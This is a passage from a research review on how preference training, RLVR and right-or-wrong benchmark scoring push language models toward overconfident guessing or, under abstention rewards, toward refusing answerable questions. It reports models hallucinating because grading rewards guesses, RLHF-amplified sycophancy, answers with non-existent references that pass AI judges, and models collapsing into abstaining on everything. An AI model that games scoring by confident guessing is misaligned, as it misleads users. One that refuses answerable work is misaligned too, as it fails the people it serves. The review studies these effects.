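where the sum runs over all possible responses y. The reward r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), so both terms fit into one logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The products π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, π*(y), and the expression becomes

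β · log Z − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π*(y)]

Z depends only on the starting model and the scores, so training can't change it. The remaining sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π*. Apart from the rescaling, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β).

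Suppose the starting model leaves a question open in 20% of its responses, and open answers score 2β lower than closed ones. Their weight relative to closed answers is multiplied by exp(−2), or about 0.135. Out of 100 responses, the 20 open ones then count as 2.7 against 80 closed ones, so their share drops to about 3%. A small penalty can cause this drop. If β is 0.1, the gap is 0.2 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means raters choose the closed answer about 55 times out of 100.

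| Share of unresolved answers at the start | After a penalty of β | After 2β | After 4β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 60% | 35% | 7% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 64% |

A model that almost always leaves a question open before preference training mostly continues to do so afterward unless the penalty is large. A moderate penalty nearly eliminates such answers if the starting model seldom gives them.

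The example assumes that training reaches the optimum. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts. A habit the model learns on questions with known answers could therefore spread to open ones, even if the reward model scores answers to open questions fairly.

The least realistic assumption is that every unresolved answer scores the same amount below every closed one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when scores vary. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their result holds for any behavior that a response either shows or doesn't. Applied to unresolved answers, and with β as defined here (theirs is the inverse), it is

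change in share = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of unresolved answers, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among them, and m₀ is the same average among all other responses. What matters is the average of the exponentials, which a few very high scores can dominate. Suppose all closed answers score 0, nine in ten unresolved answers score β lower, and one in ten, perhaps the ones that explain the evidence well, score 3β higher. Unresolved answers then score lower on average, yet their share rises from 20% to 37%. A bias in the average score therefore doesn't settle what strong optimization will do, although with weak optimization the average score does decide the direction.

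Shapira and colleagues also analyze a simpler method called best-of-N, in which the model writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. If closed answers always score higher, even slightly, the user gets an unresolved answer only when all N responses are unresolved. If 20% of the model's responses are unresolved before selection and N is 4, that happens about once in 600 prompts.

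### Confidence before and after training

If preference training penalizes doubt, models should be more confident afterwards than their accuracy justifies. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report gave an early and much-cited example. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes it, base models, which are trained only to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves.

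Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and chat versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on a test of academic knowledge. It measures a model's confidence by the probability the model gives each answer option. Expected calibration error averaged 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the chat versions in their usual chat format. Most of the increase remained without the chat format, so the training itself was mainly responsible.

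The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence in each of the four options in turn, as a percentage, and the average error rose from 0.39 to 0.61. This is a severe test, because three of the four options are always wrong. The models were more confident in an option when it was presented as their own answer than when a user suggested it. This comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the supervised training before it.

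Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates the effects of supervised training and preference training by using four families of open models whose developers released a version from each stage. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions (average confidence minus accuracy) was higher after preference training than after supervised training in all four families, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The four families share much of their preference data, so they are not four independent tests.

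Moon could largely undo this overconfidence by rescaling each model's probabilities with a single number, called a temperature, that makes them more even. Calibration was then about as good as before preference training. The probabilities also still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, so preference training had not erased the information about which answers were doubtful.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used 22,267 trivia questions to test one of the same models, Tülu 3 8B, at every stage of its training. They counted wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token. These near-certain errors made up 0.28% of all answers from the base model, 1.16% after supervised training, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after RLVR. Near-certain correct answers also became more common, rising from 6.5% to 24.6%, so part of the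 increase in errors comes from the model being surer of everything. But the share of near-certain answers that were wrong also rose, from about 4% to 13%.

The exact size of the increase is uncertain, because Huang and colleagues report 23, 38 and 63 near-certain errors for the same base model in different parts of the paper. They also measured the model's probabilities rather than its wording, and a model can give "Mozart" a probability of 97% even in a sentence that begins "I'm not sure, but".

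None of these comparisons shows that raters' dislike of doubt caused the change. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment in which DPO worsened a small Qwen model's calibration without any rater preferences. The chosen responses were correct labels or reference answers, and the rejected ones were wrong labels or empty text. Supervised training on the same data left the model well calibrated. DPO rewards a growing gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which can make a model overconfident whatever distinguishes the two. The empty responses may have had a separate effect, since they trained the model to favor any reference answer over none.

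*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that the effect also varies with the training method and with whether researchers measure confidence before, during or after the model's written reasoning. This variation may help explain why Leng and colleagues found worse calibration in fewer than half of their comparisons.

### Rewarding agreement and certainty

Researchers can also test whether a deliberately bad reward damages calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompts. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting the planted answer and got 0.2 for hedging. It could earn up to half a point more for words that express certainty.

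After 750 training steps, calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before training and 0.099 for a model trained on ordinary trivia answers. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 against the original model), so the "collapse" in the title did not happen in this experiment. Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training. In a check before training, it corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts.

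The result neither supports nor rules out a small effect. It also isn't a clean test of a penalty on doubt, because the reward for hedging was higher than the reward for correcting the user. Since Sahoo measured the probabilities of the four options, a model that had only learned to sound more certain could have had the same calibration error as before.

### Abstention in the same model

If confidence alone determined whether a model abstains, abstention should fall as overconfidence rises. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with AbstentionBench, a set of 20 datasets, and included Tülu 3 at each stage of its training. They measured abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. The table lists their averages alongside the near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues counted.

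| Stage of Tülu 3 | Abstention recall, 8B model | Abstention recall, 70B model | Near-certain wrong answers, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% | 0.28% |
| Supervised training | 43% | 57% | 1.16% |
| DPO | 53% | 67% | 2.79% |
| RLVR | 51% | 66% | 3.83% |

DPO raised abstention recall by 10 points in both sizes of model, so preference training did not make Tülu 3 abstain less across the board. Meta's chat versions of the same Llama base models, which went through several rounds of supervised training and DPO, also abstained more than the base models did.

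One clear decline is not visible in the average. When the text supplied with a question lacked a needed fact, Tülu 3 abstained less after training than the base model had. The sharp drop came during supervised training, before any preference labels were used, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such questions. RLVR then lowered average recall by another one or two points, a small change in the direction one would expect from a reward that gives credit only for right answers.

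The 20 tested models had the least trouble overall with questions whose answers are unknown, the closest match to "nobody knows". Most of the models abstained almost every time on Known Unknowns, a dataset that includes questions about future events and unsolved problems. Llama 3.1 8B was one exception to the general ranking. It abstained on 79% of the questions with unknown answers but did better on stale questions and those with unclear intent. Its worst category was false premises, at 53%.

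### Why confidence and abstention can rise together

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) describe abstention as a two-stage decision, which is a useful way to think about these results. In their account, a model forms a level of confidence and then abstains if it is below some threshold. To test the first stage, they changed a model's internal activations directly. Boosting its confidence made it abstain less, and suppressing its confidence made it abstain more.

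In this account, training can change how often a model abstains by moving the threshold for abstaining, without changing its uncertainty. Two models with the same knowledge can then behave quite differently. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both answered 38.8% of the questions acceptably, but Llama made up answers to 30% and Gemma to 59%, because Llama abstained much more often.

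A prompt can also change how often a model abstains. Moon prompted models to abstain if their chance of being correct was below 75%, and they abstained 20% of the time on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% then had almost no effect. A training stage that only makes "I don't know" a more familiar reply could similarly raise abstention without making the model better at judging what it knows.

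Kumaran and colleagues used only questions that had answers, and their account applies better to "I don't know" than to "nobody knows". Training that sharpens a model's probabilities could even make the model say more firmly that the composer of the "Twinkle, Twinkle" tune is unknown.

This suggests one explanation for the Tülu 3 results. Training on preference data may teach a model to recognize certain kinds of open question while discouraging doubt elsewhere. A question about which country will host the 2050 Olympics is clearly about the future, and almost any model will decline to name a country. Under the formula for the optimal policy, such answers should remain common after a moderate penalty, because the starting model gives them close to 100% of the time. A question about who composed a famous tune looks just like thousands of questions that have answers. The starting model may leave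 it open only one time in five, and the same penalty suppresses these answers the most.

The overlap between Tülu 3's training data and the benchmark is another reason to expect this pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that both the training data and AbstentionBench draw on CoCoNot, a collection of prompts that a model shouldn't simply comply with. The test questions came from a separate part of CoCoNot, but Tülu 3 was still trained on similar ones, so some of its improvement may not extend to other kinds of open questions.

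The rise may also be partly due to the benchmark's broad definition of abstention. If DPO trained Tülu 3 to write fuller answers with more caveats, recall would rise even if answers stating that nobody knows became no more common. The AI judge's instructions also include a label for whether abstention was appropriate. The instructions describe the label as potentially noisy, but a judge that relied on it in borderline cases would count more responses as abstentions when abstention was appropriate. Neither problem would necessarily favor the DPO version over the earlier one, but sorting the same responses into hedges, "I don't know" and statements that the question is open would show which of them DPO had made more common.

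These explanations are compatible, and the published averages can't separate them. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same preference pairs, reversing the labels only where one answer settles the question and the other leaves it open. Without such a comparison, there is much stronger evidence that preference training makes models overconfident on answerable questions than that it makes them give settled answers to open ones.

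### Reasoning models and newer systems

The largest drop in recall in AbstentionBench was in models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these with the ordinary models they were built from. A version of Llama trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 had a recall of 46%, compared with 66% for the original, and s1.1, a version of Qwen, had 43%, compared with 71%. The average drop is 24 percentage points, but it is based on only two pairs of models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 66%, close to the 69% of its non-reasoning GPT-4o.

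The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. A model might note that a math problem lacked a number, then make one up and solve the problem. The judge found more abstentions when it was given the reasoning as well as the answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, instructed five open reasoning models to write "I don't know" if a math problem lacked information. On one set of unanswerable problems, the models did so only 17% to 54% of the time. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier using a model's internal activations could usually tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. The models apparently had the relevant information but didn't act on it.

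This loss has little to do with raters' preferences. Developers made both reasoning models in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison by training ordinary chat models to imitate written reasoning, not by collecting new preferences. The problems in Liu and colleagues' study were also not open questions, because they lacked information that a user could have supplied.

The models originally tested on AbstentionBench are from 2024 and early 2025. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from a test that includes math problems with a missing number. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing, but the reasoning versions were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while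 the ordinary chat versions were generally better at abstaining.

No published AbstentionBench results appear to cover the leading closed models of 2026, but other tests include some recent ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning settings when it had to plan a robot's actions from faulty instructions. But *KGHaluBench* found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of its questions, so modern training doesn't eliminate abstention.

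Among current models, abstention can depend far more on the model than on whether a correct answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Even when the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, two models from the same company. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models. An Arctic scientist could still have supplied the missing answers, though, so the altered questions weren't open.

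## Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A model can learn to answer questions it should leave open even if no rater has ever marked down an expression of doubt. A scoring system that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for any other response is enough. Many tests of language models are scored this way, and so is the usual reward in RLVR.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns a points (less than 1) and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

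p − (1 − p) · L

This is more than a, the score for abstaining, when

p > (L + a) / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Credit for abstaining (a) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.75 | 75% |

If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A model asked for an obscure councillor's birthday could name a random date and be right about once in 365 tries. Subtracting points for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. If a wrong answer loses L points and the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − 1 on average when L is 1, which is positive only if p is above 50%. When L is 9, answering earns 10p − 9 on average, so an answer with an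 80% chance of being right loses one point on average, and one with a 95% chance gains half a point.

An open question is a special case, because no verdict can be known to be right. If right-or-wrong scoring treats "nobody knows" as abstaining, it earns zero, and so does any guess. In practice, though, a model can rarely be certain that a question is open. If there is even a 2% chance that the answer key lists "Mozart", naming Mozart has a higher expected score than abstaining. A penalty of only 0.05 points for wrong answers would reverse that, because a guess would then need almost a 5% chance of being right to score better than abstaining.

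### Benchmarks that give no credit for doubt

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state the zero-threshold case as a formal result and use it to help explain why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. The result covers any grader that scores every response 0 or 1, gives all abstentions 0, and gives at least one other response 1. The test-taker doesn't know which response would score 1, but the number of plausible responses is finite, so at least one must have some chance of being right and an average score above zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers are right.

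The proof is simple, and the argument depends more on how common right-or-wrong grading is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which an AI judge grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors, so "I don't know" could still score lower than a partly invented answer.

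Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that benchmarks affect training indirectly. Developers choose their data and methods partly by benchmark scores, so a change that makes a model abstain more can look like a step backward. In their example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but it got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. The audit and this example show that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects developers' decisions.

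### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, along with the matching penalty L. With no credit for abstaining, the threshold rule gives L = t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 90% gives 9. If a benchmark doesn't state its penalty, a model that guesses readily will win under some penalties and one that abstains readily will win under others. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do well under all of them by guessing when the penalty is low and abstaining when it is high. The researchers want to add stated thresholds and penalties to the main benchmarks, because developers give little attention to separate tests of hallucination.

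For the 2026 paper, they tried the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer watching the score would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the credit for abstaining, the safeguard improved the score at every threshold. (At a threshold of zero, where abstaining earns nothing, it picked the better of the two answers instead.)

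The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower without the safeguard than they would have by abstaining on every question.

One objection is that a reward for abstaining doesn't give a model a way to recognize when it should abstain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that language models can't detect that a statement lacks support, so "I don't know" is just another pattern of words they learn to produce. The objection is right about the reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, also cautions that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of success.

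However, Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's internal confidence predicted both its errors and its abstentions. When given no confidence threshold, the model was about equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence, and it abstained more often below that.

Having a signal doesn't guarantee that a model can compare it with a stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models using Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Some versions made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. Even when Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, they averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The four larger models in the 2026 paper at least responded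 to the threshold in the right direction, so model size may explain part of the difficulty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier groups that had trouble training one model to follow many thresholds. One blamed the noise from varying the threshold during training, and the other argued that a single model lacks the capacity to suit every penalty.

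A different objection is that a model can avoid errors by becoming useless. In *KGHaluBench*, the open model GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56% of the questions. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that abstains should at least tell users where to find reliable information. A good answer that leaves a question open also reports what people have already established.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It leaves no obvious place for hedges or partial answers and gives no special credit for knowing that a question is open. Answering "The composer is unknown" can take as much knowledge as giving a name or a date, but a grader that treats it as an abstention would score it the same as "I don't know".

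### AA-Omniscience

Some benchmarks already subtract points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested models from the memory of their training alone, without search, on 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. Their main score is

100 · (correct − wrong) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers score zero, and a wrong answer loses one point. With L = 1 and a = 0, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the prompt, but this prompt says only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

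When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% right, but it answered 81% of the rest incorrectly instead of declining, which works out to a score of about −10.

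GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reached 57% accuracy, a record for the benchmark at the time, according to the website Live in the Future. But on nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right, or about 38% of all questions, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. These figures would give it a score a little under 20, well above GPT-5's. The improvement came from answering more questions correctly, since GPT-5.5 was no more likely to abstain when it couldn't. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are more useful for showing how the score works than for ranking today's models.

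Every question in AA-Omniscience has a single known answer, so "nobody knows" would always be false. The benchmark measures whether models abstain when they lack the answer, and a model could do well on it without being able to recognize an open question.

### When the score becomes the training reward

In RLVR, the score is the reward, so the incentive to guess acts on the model directly. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured its effect by training four small open models on about 40,000 competition math problems with known answers. They also had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems to make them unanswerable, for example by replacing the set of numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers". Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

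After ordinary training, all four models said "I don't know" to unanswerable problems less often. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate dropped from 30% to 8%. The largest relative declines were over 80%, though the models had seldom abstained to begin with. These declines are much steeper than the one or two points Tülu 3 lost on AbstentionBench after RLVR.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

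| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable word problems | "I don't know" on SelfAware | Accuracy on school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The mixture had a large effect on the three bigger models, but it lowered accuracy on school math by 2 to 5 points. The SelfAware results are the most relevant here because that collection includes open questions, such as whether we are alone in the universe. A math model that answers "I don't know" to 99% of them may have learned to recognize unanswerable questions in general, or it may answer most factual questions that way. Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in math, so we can't tell from their results which explanation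 is right. They also counted only "I don't know", which is a weaker claim than "nobody knows".

A model earns 1 point for solving an answerable problem, 1 point for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise. If q is the probability that a problem is unanswerable and p is the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable, then answering earns (1 − q) · p on average and abstaining earns q. A model that is sure a problem has a solution therefore earns more on average by guessing than by admitting doubt, however small its chance of being right.

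The share of unanswerable problems also matters. A model that can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones should answer whenever p is above 11% if a tenth of the problems are unanswerable, but never if half are. In the experiment, a mixture with 50% unanswerable problems further increased the rate of "I don't know" answers but lowered Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems from 36% to 25%.

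### Scoring answers to unsolved questions

The benchmark *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter kind of grading. Its 500 questions had gone unanswered for at least two years on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They have no answer key, so AI judges screen the models' answers before human experts check them. One of the judges' prompts includes an instruction not to accept an answer that "just states that this is an open problem".

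That rule makes sense for finding solutions. The experts already know that the question is unsolved, and a model could give the same reply to all 500 questions without helping anyone. Giving up can also be a mistake. Human reviewers accepted four of OpenAI o3-pro's answers to UQ questions. Other questions in UQ may be unsolved only because the right person never saw them. The researchers identified an old science fiction comic that one user had described from memory. "Nobody knows" would have been false for that question, since other readers surely remembered the comic.

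The same rule would be harmful as a general training reward. A true statement that a question is open would earn nothing, while an invented solution would earn a point whenever it fooled the judges. The expected reward depends on how likely an answer is to pass, which can be very different from how likely it is to be right. o3-pro got an answer past the judges on 15% of the questions. Across all the models tested, at least one answer passed on 144 questions. Experts checked answers to 91 of these and found a correct one for only 10. Wrong answers are probably overrepresented among those checked, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist.

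Nie and colleagues built the judges to save experts' time, but a developer who needs rewards for questions without an answer key might reuse them to train models. Giving some credit for correctly saying that a question is open would weaken the incentive to guess. If the credit were 0.2 points, attempting a solution would raise the expected score only if its chance of passing were above 20%, which is higher than o3-pro's average. The judges would also need to check whether the question is open. Otherwise, a model could get the same credit for the forgotten comic as for an unsolved problem in mathematics.

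## Rewards for abstaining and how they fail

A developer who wants to stop rewarding guesses can add a third level to the training reward. A *ternary reward* might give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In some experiments such rewards cut wrong answers by more than half. In others, models learned to abstain on every question, including ones they could answer. This research rewards "I don't know" on questions that have known answers, and none of it rewards a model for saying that nobody knows the answer.

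### Fewer wrong answers, at a price

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used these three values to train two open chat models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory.

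| Model | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (instructions only) | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| | Binary | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| | Ternary | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None (instructions only) | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| | Binary | 29% | 71% | 1% |
| | Ternary | 19% | 13% | 69% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention. The ternary reward cut wrong answers by 61% for Llama and 79% for Qwen, but both models gave fewer correct answers than before training. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four collections, Qwen abstained 91% of the time and its share of correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. The results were better when the researchers supplied retrieved documents with each question. With the documents, Llama's correct answers rose from 38% to 44% and its wrong answers fell from 54% to 19%.

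A penalty of one point is too mild for some uses and too harsh for others, so Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied it in *Honesty over Accuracy*, scoring a wrong answer −λ. They first tested whether stating the penalty in the prompt was enough to make models abstain. Even when the prompt set the penalty as high as 100 points, eleven then-leading models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong.

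The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and got fewer than 2% wrong.

The researchers trained a newer model, Qwen3.5 4B, on difficult math problems. A penalty of 1 nearly halved its wrong answers, from 11.4% to 6.25%, and reduced its correct answers by only about one per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems, losing about 26 correct answers per 100 problems to avoid about 9 wrong ones. That is a good trade if each mistake loses ten points, but probably a bad one for a student who wants help with homework.

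*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. The models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, answered medical entrance exam questions with four possible answers and "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
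|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise. When the reward for abstaining was 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether. Always abstaining earned it 0.30 points per question, only slightly less than the 0.32 or so it would have averaged if it had kept behaving as it did at a reward of 0.

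Granite had the opposite problem on math questions without answer options. It answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them before training and to none afterwards, because training can't reinforce a response the model almost never gives. Jha and colleagues then trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained 39% of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its correct ones from 46% to 35%.

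### The abstention trap

These experiments used versions of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. In the standard version, each response gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a hard question. Six are wrong (reward −1) and two abstain (reward 0). The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Abstaining has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

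The size of the reward gap cancels out. If a wrong answer scored −20, the average would be −15 and the standard deviation 8.66, and abstaining would again get +1.73. If a wrong answer scored −1 and abstaining scored −0.9, abstaining would still get +1.73. In groups with no correct answer, the exact rewards make no difference as long as abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer.

This may explain why Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, had so little success adjusting TruthRL. They retrained models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and tested nine combinations of model and question set. In eight of them, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, the model answered fewer questions as the reward for abstaining went down, the opposite of what a developer would want.

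*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "abstention trap". Among the groups of eight responses to a question that influence abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common early in training. The model therefore learned to abstain before it learned to recall more correct answers. Once all eight responses to a question are abstentions, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing more from that question. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with TruthRL's reward, it abstained on 83% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset and answered 12% correctly, down from 23% before training.

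KARL uses the group of responses to estimate whether the model knows the answer. If at least one response is correct, abstentions lose a point, just as wrong answers do. If none is correct, abstentions earn a point. In an initial stage, part of the training data uses a reward that scores abstentions and wrong answers the same, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain.

Llama 3.1 8B answered 43% of Natural Questions correctly and 17% wrongly after training with KARL, compared with 35% and 12% after training with TruthRL's reward. KARL's model answered more questions, but 72% of its answers were right, against 75% for TruthRL's. A single correct response is also weak evidence that a model knows the answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model guessing at random has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries, and KARL would then count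 abstaining as a mistake.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the advantage of abstaining after it is divided by the standard deviation. It adds 1 − 2s, where s is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. This discourages abstaining on easy questions, but in the group with six wrong answers it would raise the advantage of abstaining from 1.73 to 2.73. TIAR scored higher than TruthRL's reward on only 17 of 31 parts of AbstentionBench, and the researchers trained each model once.

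### Why a collapsed model stays collapsed

Dividing by the standard deviation is only part of the problem. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyze a collapse that can happen without it. They treat the decision to answer as a switch that is on with probability σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts and v₀ is its starting value. If answering a question earns m points on average, the total push on v is

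σ′(v) · [m − β · (v − v₀)], where σ′(v) = σ(v) · (1 − σ(v))

The first term comes from the reward, and the second from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty should pull back a model that is collapsing into abstention, but σ′(v) multiplies both terms. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries, so a model that almost always abstains gets hardly any push back toward answering.

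This collapse can occur only if answering every question earns less on average than abstaining on every question. Questions must also share some of the model's parameters, so that learning to abstain on hard questions makes the model more likely to abstain on easy ones. During the collapse, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so a developer who watched only that curve would think training was going well.

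Jha and colleagues' results fit the first condition. Before training, Granite got 47% of the medical questions right and 53% wrong when it had to answer them all, which would earn −0.06 points on average. After training, it abstained heavily only at abstention rewards of 0 and 0.3, the two settings where always abstaining would earn more than that. Qwen would have earned 0.35 on average by answering everything, slightly more than the highest abstention reward, and it never collapsed into heavy abstention.

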